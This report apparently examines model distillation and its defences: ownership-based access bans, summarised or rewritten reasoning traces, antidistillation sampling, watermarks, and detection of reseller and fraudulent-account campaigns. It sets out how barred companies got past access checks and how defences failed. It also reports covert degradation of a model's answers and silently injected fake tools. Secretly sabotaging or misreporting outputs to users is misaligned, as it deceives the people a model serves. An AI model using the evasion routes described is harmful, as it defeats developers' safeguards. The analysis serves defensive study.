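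The Affiliates Rule was in force for only about six weeks before the government suspended it in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) describes the extension as a reprieve for the truce. Anthropic's rule has stayed in force throughout.

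| | Anthropic's rule | Treasury's 50% rule | Commerce's Affiliates Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose ownership counts | Companies with headquarters in any unsupported region | Parties under blocking sanctions | Parties on the Entity List and some other lists |
| Threshold | More than 50% | 50% or more | 50% or more |
| Several owners | Not explained | Stakes added together | Stakes added together |
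| Control without 50% ownership | Covered, but not defined | Not covered | Not covered, but calls for further checks |
| Consequence | No access to Claude | Property blocked and dealings forbidden | Export restrictions, usually a licence requirement |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The most important difference is that the government's rules cover companies owned by parties that officials have listed, whereas Anthropic's covers companies owned by any Chinese company. For example, the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese furniture maker that is on no US list would not trigger either government rule, but it could not use Claude.

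### Lost revenue and the response of competitors

An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". The executive accepted that some of this business would go to competitors, but called the step necessary. If Anthropic's estimate is roughly right, companies under Chinese control had been substantial customers, not just occasional users who got around a regional block.

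Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who had worked for 15 years at international firms in China, told AFP that the ban's commercial effect might be modest, because American AI companies already faced barriers in China and the affected groups had been choosing local technology. The two assessments are compatible, because a few hundred million dollars is a lot for most companies but less significant for Anthropic, which had just raised $13 billion and reported more than 300,000 business customers.

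The Financial Times named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba as companies that the rule might affect. All three develop their own models, which they could use instead of Anthropic's. Smaller Chinese-owned companies could turn to Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, Moonshot's Kimi or Zhipu's GLM. Alibaba and Zhipu had already tried to win over customers who lost access to OpenAI in 2024. The Decoder expected the ban to have little effect in China until models trained on advanced foreign chips became much better than those trained on Chinese hardware.

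Losing customers to Chinese models also has a strategic downside. Lo (2026), in the South China Morning Post column *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI*, argued that cutting off foreign users draws the world's attention to China's open alternatives. The column was about a later and different restriction, a US order in June 2026 that cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models. The argument is weaker for the ownership rule, which doesn't affect most foreign customers. But a Singapore company that loses Claude because of its Chinese parent has the same reason to try Qwen, and money it once paid to Anthropic may help fund Qwen's development.

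Cook called the rule the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major US AI company, and predicted that people would ask whether others should follow. There is little sign that other companies did. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*, Anthropic still described itself in July 2026 as the only frontier AI company that restricts sales to companies under Chinese control, including their subsidiaries abroad, and neither OpenAI nor Google had a similar rule.

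OpenAI's *Supported Countries and Territories* warns customers that OpenAI may block accounts for accessing its API, or offering access to it, outside the listed places. This rule is based on location, so a Chinese-owned company operating in a listed country would comply with it, though OpenAI could still close the company's account for other reasons, including distillation. Cloud companies that sell Claude must keep Chinese-controlled customers from using it because Anthropic's rule extends to their platforms, but the rule does not require them to withhold other developers' models from those customers.

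The rule is a weaker defence against distillation because not every US developer has adopted it. A Chinese-owned company that wants answers from a strong American model, and doesn't much mind which one, can buy them from Anthropic's competitors. A law that applied to all US developers would remove this problem. Zhou (2026) reports in *The China Clause* that Anthropic, in the filing for its stock-market listing, warns investors that future US rules could limit its ability to serve customers linked to China. Such a law might cost Anthropic less than it would cost competitors that still serve Chinese-controlled businesses, since Anthropic already turns those businesses away.

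### The effect on lawful customers

The main objection to the rule is that it punishes customers who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic's terms already prohibited distillation before September 2025, so the companies newly excluded are those that were obeying the terms. A Singapore firm that uses Claude to answer customers' questions can lose access because of who owns it, even if it pays its bills, passes an identity check and never trains a model.

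A firm cut off under the ban has little recourse. Anthropic accepts no liability for losses caused by a suspension and can end a contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. The Commerce Department's Affiliates Rule lets a foreign subsidiary apply for an exclusion, which the government can grant if it sees no significant risk that the subsidiary will divert goods to its listed owner. Anthropic's announcement includes no comparable exemption for low-risk companies.

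The rule also blocks far more activity than distillation requires. If Anthropic gave up $200 million in revenue, a dataset like DeepSeek's, at about $260,000, would account for 0.13% of it, so most of the lost business was probably ordinary use.

But the same arithmetic also supports Anthropic's case. If the cost of a useful dataset can be such a small part of a large customer's spending, the requests that produce it are hard to find among millions of legitimate ones. Anthropic can check who owns a customer before the first request, without having to prove what the customer intends to do with the answers. This argument is strongest for groups such as ByteDance and Alibaba, which run many businesses alongside their AI laboratories. If Anthropic barred only the laboratories, a sister company that sells clothes or advertising could buy the answers and pass them on.

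Distillation is a weak reason to bar a Chinese-controlled furniture maker with no connection to an AI developer. Anthropic could address distillation by barring only corporate groups that train their own models. Its broader rule has to rest on legal compulsion and military use, since any company can receive an order from its government. But a European company with offices and staff in China can also come under Chinese legal pressure, and the rule does not cover it as long as it uses Claude outside China.

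Anthropic's ban takes effect at once only against companies that truthfully report a Chinese parent, since those that conceal their ownership keep access until Anthropic finds out. In July 2026, *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) relayed reports that Ant Group and ByteDance had continued to reach Claude through overseas entities and cloud services. Ant's staff reportedly used corporate accounts through a Singapore entity, the route the rule was meant to close, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*.

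Some individual users have also reported losing access, although nationality is not part of the ownership test. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* describes a version of the policy, in effect from 12 November 2026, under which both a user's location and a company's ownership affect access. One paying user said that Anthropic had accepted a Chinese passport but later withdrew access. Another reported passing a review on 31 October, then losing the account after a second review on 12 November. Others said they had kept using Claude after checks involving Chinese passports. These are users' own reports, and some of those affected may have been in China or using a reseller. Anthropic had not published the number of checks or closures by 12 November, so outsiders cannot tell how many eligible customers it had turned away.

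## Hiding or altering what a model shows

A customer that passes an identity check and has no Chinese parent company can still train a model on the answers it buys, so developers also limit what those answers contain. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show customers summaries instead of their models' full reasoning traces. Researchers have tested more aggressive methods, which alter a model's text so that another model trained on it learns less or picks up a detectable mark.

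### Why reasoning traces are worth hiding

A student model learns from every token of the teacher's text, so a full reasoning trace teaches it far more than a final answer alone. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) trained a student with 7 billion weights on 10,000 responses from a teacher with 14 billion. The student solved 67.8% of 500 competition mathematics problems when the responses included the teacher's working, but 31.4% when they contained only final answers, which was worse than before any distillation. Training on final answers alone seems to have taught the student to skip steps.

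This result probably exaggerates the value of the reasoning steps. Removing them also cut the teacher's own score from 78.4% to 12.6%, although deleting the steps should not make a correct final answer wrong. The removal may have lost or garbled many of the answers, in which case the student was also learning from bad data.

The student's score on a programming test did not fall, perhaps because a program already contains the logic of its solution. Even if a developer hides the model's reasoning, it still has to show customers the program they are paying for.

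### Summaries and encrypted reasoning

When OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces in September 2024, it showed ChatGPT users a model-written summary instead. OpenAI added summaries to its API in April 2025, though many customers had to verify their identity to read them. Anthropic has summarised Claude's reasoning by default since Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) note in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that Google's Gemini models also return summaries. They add that, besides preventing distillation, summaries can stop a model from leaking passwords and API keys it has memorised.

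Anthropic extended this approach with Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. When Fable 5 works as an agent, it writes short passages between steps such as reading a file or searching the web. These passages can also reveal its reasoning, so Anthropic sends any passage of 50 to 500 tokens to a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which replaces it with a shorter paraphrase.

To test its defences, Anthropic trained base models on transcripts from real use of Claude. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* states that the defences clearly reduced these models' gains in agentic coding and cyberattack skills, but that results in biology were mixed. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

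Claude needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long conversation. The API returns this reasoning as an encrypted "thinking block", which the customer's software sends back with the next request but cannot read. In September 2026 Anthropic described preserved thinking, an additional protection introduced with Fable 5.1. The API now checks that a thinking block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it, and returns an error if they don't match.

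According to Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking*, the rule applies on Fable 5.1 and the 5.5 versions of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most distillation from new accounts. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it applies to every API account. On several of these models, only the account that created a thinking block, or an account linked to it, can use that block. This makes it harder for a banned distiller to continue with a new account.

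The rule also affects honest customers whose software edits earlier parts of a conversation, for example to shorten it or change the available tools. They can have the API drop the thinking blocks instead of returning an error, but Claude then continues without its earlier reasoning and may produce many more tokens. Anthropic says that it still supports legitimate edits through other features, and that unchanged conversations are faster and cheaper to process.

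Distillers nevertheless recovered some of Claude's hidden reasoning, as Anthropic reported in September 2026.

### Antidistillation sampling

Another approach is to let customers read the trace but make it bad training material. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this as the teacher model generates the trace, by raising the probability of tokens that are plausible under that model but would make a student model trained on them worse.

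The developer doesn't know which student a rival will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in, or proxy. Let $\theta_P$ be the proxy's weights and $\ell$ its loss on a set of test problems, where a higher loss means worse performance. The harm from a candidate token $x$ is the change in that loss after one small training step on $x$:

$$\Delta(x)=\ell\big(\theta_P+\eta\,\nabla\log p(x;\theta_P)\big)-\ell(\theta_P)$$

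Here $\eta$ is the size of the step. The teacher, with weights $\theta_T$ and temperature $\tau$, then picks each token with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\log p(x;\theta_T)+\lambda\,\Delta(x)\Big)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. At zero, the teacher writes normally.

Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, with $\tau=1$. If $\lambda\Delta$ is −0.5 for the first token and +0.5 for the other two, the probabilities become about 0.36, 0.63 and 0.02. The teacher now usually outputs the token that was second most likely, but the implausible third token remains rare.

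Calculating $\Delta$ directly would mean a separate training step and a full test for every token in the vocabulary, each time the teacher writes a word. Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. They work out once which change to the proxy's weights would raise its loss fastest, call this direction $g$, and keep a second copy of the proxy that they have moved a small distance $\epsilon$ that way. The harm is then approximately

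$$\hat\Delta(x)=\frac{\log p(x;\theta_P+\epsilon g)-\log p(x;\theta_P)}{\epsilon}$$

A token scores highly if the damaged copy assigns it a higher probability than the original does. Scoring takes only two runs of a small model for each token the teacher generates.

The teacher in the experiments was one of DeepSeek's distilled R1 models, with 7 billion weights. The method worked even though it was designed against a proxy from Alibaba's Qwen family and the student came from Meta's Llama family. With the teacher still at 70% accuracy, the student ended up worse than if it had never been trained on the teacher's outputs. Simply making the teacher's choices more random had the same effect only after the teacher's accuracy had dropped to 20%.

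The method still makes the teacher model much less accurate for honest users. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the milder range of settings, the method reduced the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by 20%. Javaheri and colleagues think that even a 10% fall would probably be too much for a commercial product.

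Accuracy also doesn't measure all of the damage. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) shows traces from this method that switch languages in the middle of an English problem or contain malformed fragments, which both customers and distillers would notice. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) reports that stronger protection often makes traces less natural. It also reports that DOGe, a rival defence that retrains the teacher's last layer, preserved the teacher's reasoning ability but lowered student performance by only 4.38%.

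### Rewriting the trace afterwards

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, let the teacher finish and then have a second model rewrite its reasoning. They want a rewriting method $R$ that satisfies two conditions:

$$\text{Acc}(S)-\text{Acc}(S_R)>\delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{Acc}(T)-\text{Acc}(T_R)\le\epsilon$$

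$S$ is a student trained on the original traces, and $S_R$ is a student trained on the rewritten traces. $T$ and $T_R$ are the teacher before and after its traces are rewritten. Rewriting should reduce the student's accuracy a lot (large $\delta$) and the teacher's very little (small $\epsilon$). The rewritten trace must also remain coherent enough to pass a quality check.

In the best version, a language model proposes several instructions for the rewriting model, the researchers train proxy students on traces rewritten under each one, and the language model uses the results to propose better instructions. Altering the text through direct mathematical optimisation worked less well.

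The teacher was again the R1 model with 7 billion weights, and the students were two Llama models and a Qwen model with 1 to 3 billion weights. Rewriting the traces reduced student accuracy by up to 61.3% compared with training on the originals, leaving it below 20% on both grade-school and competition mathematics. More capable students lost more accuracy, and paraphrasing the traces before training did not help a student's developer.

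The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on the grade-school problems and 22% on the competition problems, because the rewriting model, gpt-oss-120b, corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. But gpt-oss-120b was far larger than the teacher. A frontier developer does not have a much stronger model to correct its best one, so it should not expect the same gain, and it would have to pay for a second model to process every trace.

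In the experiment, an honest user also counts as unharmed if the final answer is right. But someone who reads the trace to learn a method or find an error would see steps that a model had rewritten to be hard to learn from.

### Watermarks that survive training

A watermark lets the student model learn from the teacher's outputs but leaves evidence that it did. Ma and colleagues used the same rewriting model to insert a secret association between a trigger and a response into 10% of the teacher's traces. A student trained on those traces learns to produce the response when given the trigger. The teacher's developer can then prompt a suspected student with the trigger and check for the response.

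With five test questions, the method detected the watermark in every trial on a Llama student with 8 billion weights, in 98% of trials on a small Qwen student and in 55% on a Llama student with 3 billion. With 20 questions, the detection rate was at least 99% for all three. The method raised no false alarms on undistilled models, except in 2% of trials on the larger Llama model with 20 questions. An older method based on swapping synonyms detected 94% to 99% of distilled students with five questions, but raised false alarms in at least 76% of tests on undistilled models.

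The watermark did not measurably harm honest users, since the teacher model scored 90.98% on grade-school mathematics with it and 88.76% without it. The watermark also survived three attempts to remove it, all of which made the student model worse at mathematics.

The false-alarm figures come from 100 trials per model. Even with zero false alarms in 100 trials, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%, which would matter in a public accusation.

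A watermark in OpenAI's outputs could have supplied some of the evidence missing from the dispute over R1. OpenAI would have needed to add it before anyone collected the data, but anyone could then have tested R1 for it, because DeepSeek published the model's weights. Even a clear positive result would have shown only that R1 was trained on watermarked text, not who collected the text or whether DeepSeek knew the origin of any dataset it bought.

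### Nine simpler defences compared

Jiang compared nine defences on the same teacher and student, using tests of mathematics, programming and conversation. The defences were three strengths of paraphrasing, three rates of deliberately wrong answers, removal of the working, and two limits on length. Jiang also measured how much each defence reduced the teacher's own scores, to estimate the harm to honest users. The table shows the undefended case and some of the results.

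| Defence | Student's mathematics score | Student's programming score | Student's conversation score (out of 10) | Average fall in the teacher's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | – |
| Strongest paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.0% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 9.8% |
| Working removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 31.1% |
| Limit of 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 4.6% |
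| Limit of 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 | 1.4% |

Removing the working was the only defence that made a large difference, and it did so only in mathematics. It also harmed users the most, but that harm has little bearing on commercial practice. OpenAI and Anthropic hide the reasoning trace but deliver the full answer, so their customers don't experience anything like the collapse in the teacher model's performance in this experiment.

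Deliberate errors were a particularly poor defense because they hurt the teacher much more than the student. When 30% of responses were wrong, the teacher's mathematics score fell by 23.5% and the student's by 1.8%. A distiller could reduce the student's loss further by checking the answers and discarding wrong ones, as DeepSeek did with R1's own output.

Paraphrasing did nothing useful here, whereas Ma and colleagues got large effects from rewriting, probably because the two methods had different aims. Jiang's paraphraser was meant to change the wording but keep the meaning, and the student model learned from the meaning. Ma and colleagues chose their rewriting instructions based on how badly student models did afterwards.

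Jiang tested only one pair of models, both from the Qwen family, and the defense might work better if the teacher and student were less alike. On the other hand, the simulated distiller was naive, because it asked each question once and trained on whatever came back.

### Query and data budgets

Most tests of these defences make the same assumption about the distiller, but Libon and colleagues argue that a claim that a defence works means little unless it specifies the distiller's resources. They separate the number of requests a distiller can make (the query budget, $Q$) from the number of different prompts it has (the data budget, $D$). Good prompts take effort to write, while repeating a request mainly costs money and risks a ban. The API's features also matter, because some give customers more influence over what the model writes.

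The researchers repeated the antidistillation sampling experiment with the same models and 5,231 grade-school mathematics problems. Even with one request per problem, simple tidying of the collected text recovered much of the accuracy the student had lost. With twice as many requests as problems, the student recovered almost fully at the three mildest settings. The same defence could therefore appear to reduce a student's accuracy by 40% or by only a few percent, depending on $Q$. When the researchers also let customers write the start of the model's response, an option that Anthropic has removed from its recent models, students nearly recovered at every setting that kept the teacher above 70% accuracy.

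A higher query budget isn't an exotic assumption. If a defence makes the teacher less accurate, honest customers will repeat their questions until they get a right answer, and a distiller can do the same. Libon and colleagues suggest testing a defence with a budget of

$$Q=D\times n$$

where $n$ is the average number of requests an honest customer needs for each correct answer. If $n$ is 1.5, a distiller with 5,231 problems gets about 7,850 requests. A stronger defence makes the teacher worse and so raises $n$, which gives the distiller more attempts. With this budget, students recovered almost completely even at some of the stronger settings.

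Identity checks and account bans can help here by limiting how many requests a distiller can make, but they don't affect how it uses text it has already collected. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested a student model that gives more weight to clean traces than to faulty ones. According to Libon and colleagues, defences were significantly less effective against this student than earlier tests had suggested.

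Javaheri and colleagues say it is also unrealistic to assume that a distiller stops training after using the teacher's text, because developers of reasoning models usually continue with reinforcement learning. In their tests, mild and moderate antidistillation sampling, which made the teacher 10% and 30% less accurate, hurt a small student at first. After reinforcement learning, that student did almost as well as one trained on clean traces. Only the strongest setting caused lasting damage, and it made the teacher 86% less accurate.

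The researchers found something similar for the summaries that companies use. After reinforcement learning, student models trained on the summaries and answers of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini did about as well as those trained on the full hidden traces. Results for Gemini Flash 3.6 were comparable, although the researchers had no full traces from that model to compare them with. Anthropic's own test of its summaries did not include reinforcement learning, so the summaries may offer less protection than the test suggested.

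These experiments used student models with at most 3 billion weights and covered only mathematics. A summary might omit more important information when a frontier model works on a long programming task. Ma and colleagues didn't try reinforcement learning after distillation, so it is unclear whether the large effect of trace rewriting would last.

### What users and outside researchers lose

A customer can learn from a summary roughly what a model did, but not whether each step was sound. This matters most for agents, which may take dozens of actions before they report back. In *Fable 5 as an agent*, a post on the forum Hacker News, a developer complained that the text Fable 5 wrote between actions arrived only as a summary and that customers could not turn off the summarizing. The developer had found the explanation in Amazon's documentation, not in Anthropic's.

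Altered answers raise a more serious problem, because a wrongly suspected customer may never find out. Unlike a blocked customer, who can appeal, they may blame their own software for the worse answers or rely on them. US agencies nonetheless advised developers in September 2026 to alter responses to suspected distillers. According to Libon and colleagues, Anthropic had already tried a form of deception: leaked source code from its programming tool, Claude Code, revealed in March 2026 that the company's API could silently add descriptions of fake tools to a session.

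Anthropic's safety documentation for Fable 5, which the software developer and blogger Willison (2026) quotes, said the company would secretly make the model less effective on some requests about developing frontier language models. Anthropic might change the customer's prompt, adjust the model's internal activity or use a slightly retrained version. It expected these changes to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

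Goldman (2026) reported on 10 June, in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, that AI researchers and developers had accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". The next day Anthropic announced that it would instead send affected requests openly to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In its apology, the company said, "We made the wrong trade-off" (WinBuzzer, 2026).

The safety documentation said that the measures against distillation would be visible, although WinBuzzer described the hidden limits as a response to suspected distillation. In the launch announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic promised to tell users whenever Opus 4.8 handled a suspected distillation request. It defended the arrangement by calling Opus 4.8 highly capable in its own right. A wrongly suspected customer would therefore get a weaker answer but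 would be told that Opus 4.8 had handled the request.

Open substitution still makes a model harder to study. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes a benchmark on which Fable 5 passed 22.0% of tasks, behind 24.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But Opus 4.8 had answered some of those tasks in its place, and the pass rate on them was 17.6%. The article argues that no outside test could measure Fable 5 directly. Turning the safeguards off would measure a model that the public can't use, while leaving them on measures a system that Anthropic can adjust at any time. (These safeguards also covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, so distillation was only part of the reason.)

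Hidden traces cause a similar problem for safety researchers outside the companies. If a model deceives a user or breaks a rule, its reasoning may help explain why, but outsiders see only a summary of it. They have to rely on the developer, which can read the full trace, to report anything troubling in it.

Anthropic's main reply is that distillation creates safety risks of its own. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using Claude to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. If a distilled model's developer publishes its weights, nobody can restore those safeguards in every downloaded copy. This is a good reason to accept some inconvenience for customers, but it is a stronger argument for restricting access to dangerous skills than for hiding all of a model's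 reasoning. Javaheri and colleagues likewise consider safeguards limited to a particular subject a sensible trade-off, such as those that stop Fable 5 from answering certain cybersecurity questions.

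## How barred companies kept access and how they were detected

In 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported that outsiders were still distilling their models, despite regional blocks, identity checks and Anthropic's ownership rule. Anthropic published the most detailed figures. In February it attributed more than 16 million exchanges (a request and its response) to three Chinese companies. In September it published counts for five companies, totaling about 190 million exchanges. Anthropic's rules barred all of these companies from using Claude.

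### The disclosures of 2026

In a memo on 12 February to the House of Representatives' committee on competition with China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models and of using new methods to get around OpenAI's defences, according to the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI described code that DeepSeek employees had written to collect outputs automatically, as well as networks of unauthorised resellers. It linked most of the distillation it had seen to China and some to Russia, but press reports of the memo give no counts. The News reported that DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

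Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published the same day, describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, apparently to copy its ability to reason in languages other than English. Google said its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning. It did not name a company behind the campaign, and attributed such attempts to businesses and researchers around the world.

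On 23 February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models) of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In April the White House alleged in a memo that there were "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" run mainly from China. The Chinese embassy called this "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

Anthropic wrote to two US senators on 10 June about what it called the largest known distillation attack on the company. It accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory of using almost 25,000 accounts, according to *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026). The operators mainly targeted Claude's software engineering and agentic reasoning skills, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. Alibaba did not immediately respond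 to Reuters.

Three more disclosures followed in September. Anthropic accused seven companies: Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, SenseTime, Xiaomi and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai). On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a cybersecurity advisory on large-scale distillation, alleging that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

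China's Ministry of Commerce had already responded to American accusations about Kimi K3, a model Moonshot released in July. According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. The US agencies also accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but object to its covert use in breach of a developer's terms. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that American AI companies themselves face lawsuits from artists, authors and publishers for allegedly training on their work without permission.

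Only Anthropic published counts for named companies. The table shows its minimum figures, with daily averages where it gave a period.

| Disclosed in | Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Not given | 150,000 | – |
| February | Moonshot | Not given | 3.4 million | – |
| February | MiniMax | Not given | 13 million | – |
| June | Alibaba | 22 April–5 June | 28.8 million | 640,000 |
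| September | Alibaba | May–July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| September | Moonshot | May–July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| September | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

### Reading the counts

The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. If the figure in the June letter included all of Alibaba's traffic up to 5 June, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges took place in the following 56 days, or about 2.2 million a day, more than three times the earlier rate. Alternatively, Anthropic may have rechecked its records and identified Alibaba traffic from May that it had missed. Anthropic reported a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, which suggests that Alibaba's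 activity did grow, but better detection could explain part of the increase.

DeepSeek's February and September counts are also hard to compare. The February count was 150,000 exchanges over an unstated period, while the September count was 12.1 million in two weeks, after Anthropic had improved its detection.

Also, not every exchange necessarily became a training example. Anthropic alleges that by the summer Moonshot and DeepSeek were passing some of their own customers' requests to Claude, and it is sure only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of those exchanges. But the counts leave out campaigns that Anthropic did not detect and transcripts that companies bought from others.

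### Resellers

Chinese AI companies generally reached Claude through resellers, according to Anthropic. A reseller holds accounts with an American developer, forwards other people's requests through them and passes back the answers. US agencies call Chinese grey-market resellers "transfer stations". Regional blocks don't stop these requests because they come from servers in supported countries. Identity checks apply to whoever opened the account, who may never send a request. The ownership rule also fails because the customer on record is the reseller, which may have no corporate link to the company that wants the answers.

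Resellers make little effort to hide from customers. In one Beijing office building, six of about 30 tenants sold access to American models, according to an occupant quoted in The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. Such companies were still advertising openly and taking payment in yuan in late November 2026, according to Feldman's *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

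Most of the demand for resold access is unrelated to distillation. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) lists students, professors, programmers and hobbyists among the customers, some of whom pay 70% to 90% less than the official price. Resellers can afford these discounts partly because they split subscriptions among several users and exploit free credits for new accounts. They also record customers' requests and the model's answers, and sell these records to companies that train models.

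These ordinary customers would probably keep resellers in business even if every AI company stopped using them. Their requests also help hide distillation. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones to make the distillation harder to detect.

### Other ways around the access rules

Anthropic describes accounts opened with false identities and stolen payment cards, which defeat checks that rely on an email address and a payment method. Where a developer requires a live selfie, intermediaries have recruited people in low-income countries to take it, according to Uren. Stolen API keys get around all the access rules, because the customer each key was stolen from has already passed any checks.

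Cloud platforms create a different weakness. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service, Amazon receives the request and promises not to share customers' inputs and outputs with model developers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), warns that Anthropic may therefore see little or nothing of a campaign on Amazon's platform. Anthropic also has to rely on Amazon to enforce the ownership rule there. CNAS argues that cloud companies have less reason than developers to look for distillation, because their success doesn't depend on any one model staying ahead. They even sell access to open-weight models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot.

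Commercial routing services, which connect a customer to many developers' models, can also hide the customer's identity from those developers. They may use their own credentials with each developer and split a customer's requests among several developers. Unlike transfer stations, they are legitimate businesses with ordinary reasons to do this. At least one offers a filter for models whose developers permit distillation, but customers choose whether to turn it on.

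A barred company can get around the ownership rule by using a shell company that hides its parent. According to Anthropic, MiniMax used one to set up a reseller that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic took this as evidence that MiniMax wanted to collect exchanges with those models for training. That is plausible, but demand for Claude in China could make such a business worth running for profit alone.

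A company that buys transcripts doesn't need an account, so access rules don't stop it. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime bought exchanges from data vendors, who had obtained them from apps and routing services that logged their users' conversations. Measures that change the text, such as summarizing hidden reasoning, still affect what these buyers get. Uren reports that some resellers charge for a frontier model but secretly use a cheaper one, so a transcript sold as Claude's may come from another model.

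Anthropic alleges that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. It accuses DeepSeek of relaying requests from some users of programming tools in a similar way. Relaying requests would give both companies a free supply of realistic tasks. It would also make distillation harder to recognise, because requests from thousands of real people vary more than scripted ones.

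The joint advisory describes broadly the same routes: developers' own APIs, foreign cloud companies, routing services and transfer stations. It adds that Chinese companies cut costs by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams. When a developer blocks one route, the Chinese companies' systems can switch automatically to another.

### How developers recognise a campaign

A single distillation request can look harmless. Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, which many honest customers might write. The prompt becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Anthropic looks for very high volume in a few subjects, repetitive structure and content that would be especially useful for training a model.

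CNAS sorts the available evidence into four kinds: prompts, which show what a customer wants; identity records, such as the account's age, email address and payment method; network data, which shows where a request appears to come from; and behaviour over time, such as volume, repeated templates and sudden moves to a newly released model. A developer can see all four on its own API. Transfer stations can disguise the customer's identity, location and behaviour, but they have to send the actual prompt for the model to answer it.

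Limits on how many requests each account can make don't work well against a large network of accounts. Xiaomi's 400,000 requests came from about 1,500 accounts over 20 days, according to Anthropic. If every account was active throughout, each made only about 13 requests a day, fewer than many individual programmers make. Alibaba's accounts were much busier, averaging around 850 exchanges a day each at the peak, but a company with an app built on Claude could easily match that.

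Anthropic looks for links between accounts. In DeepSeek's case, it found accounts with synchronised traffic, identical usage patterns and shared payment methods. It interpreted the timing as an attempt to split work among accounts to run faster and attract less attention.

The advisory recommends watching for three similar signs: unusually heavy use for a subscription, new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and individual customers with as much traffic as a large company. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls this a fairly conventional extension of how security teams already detect unusual activity.

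### Connecting accounts to a company

Linked accounts show that someone is running a network, but they don't identify the operator. Anthropic said Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so two accounts on the same network don't necessarily belong to the same company.

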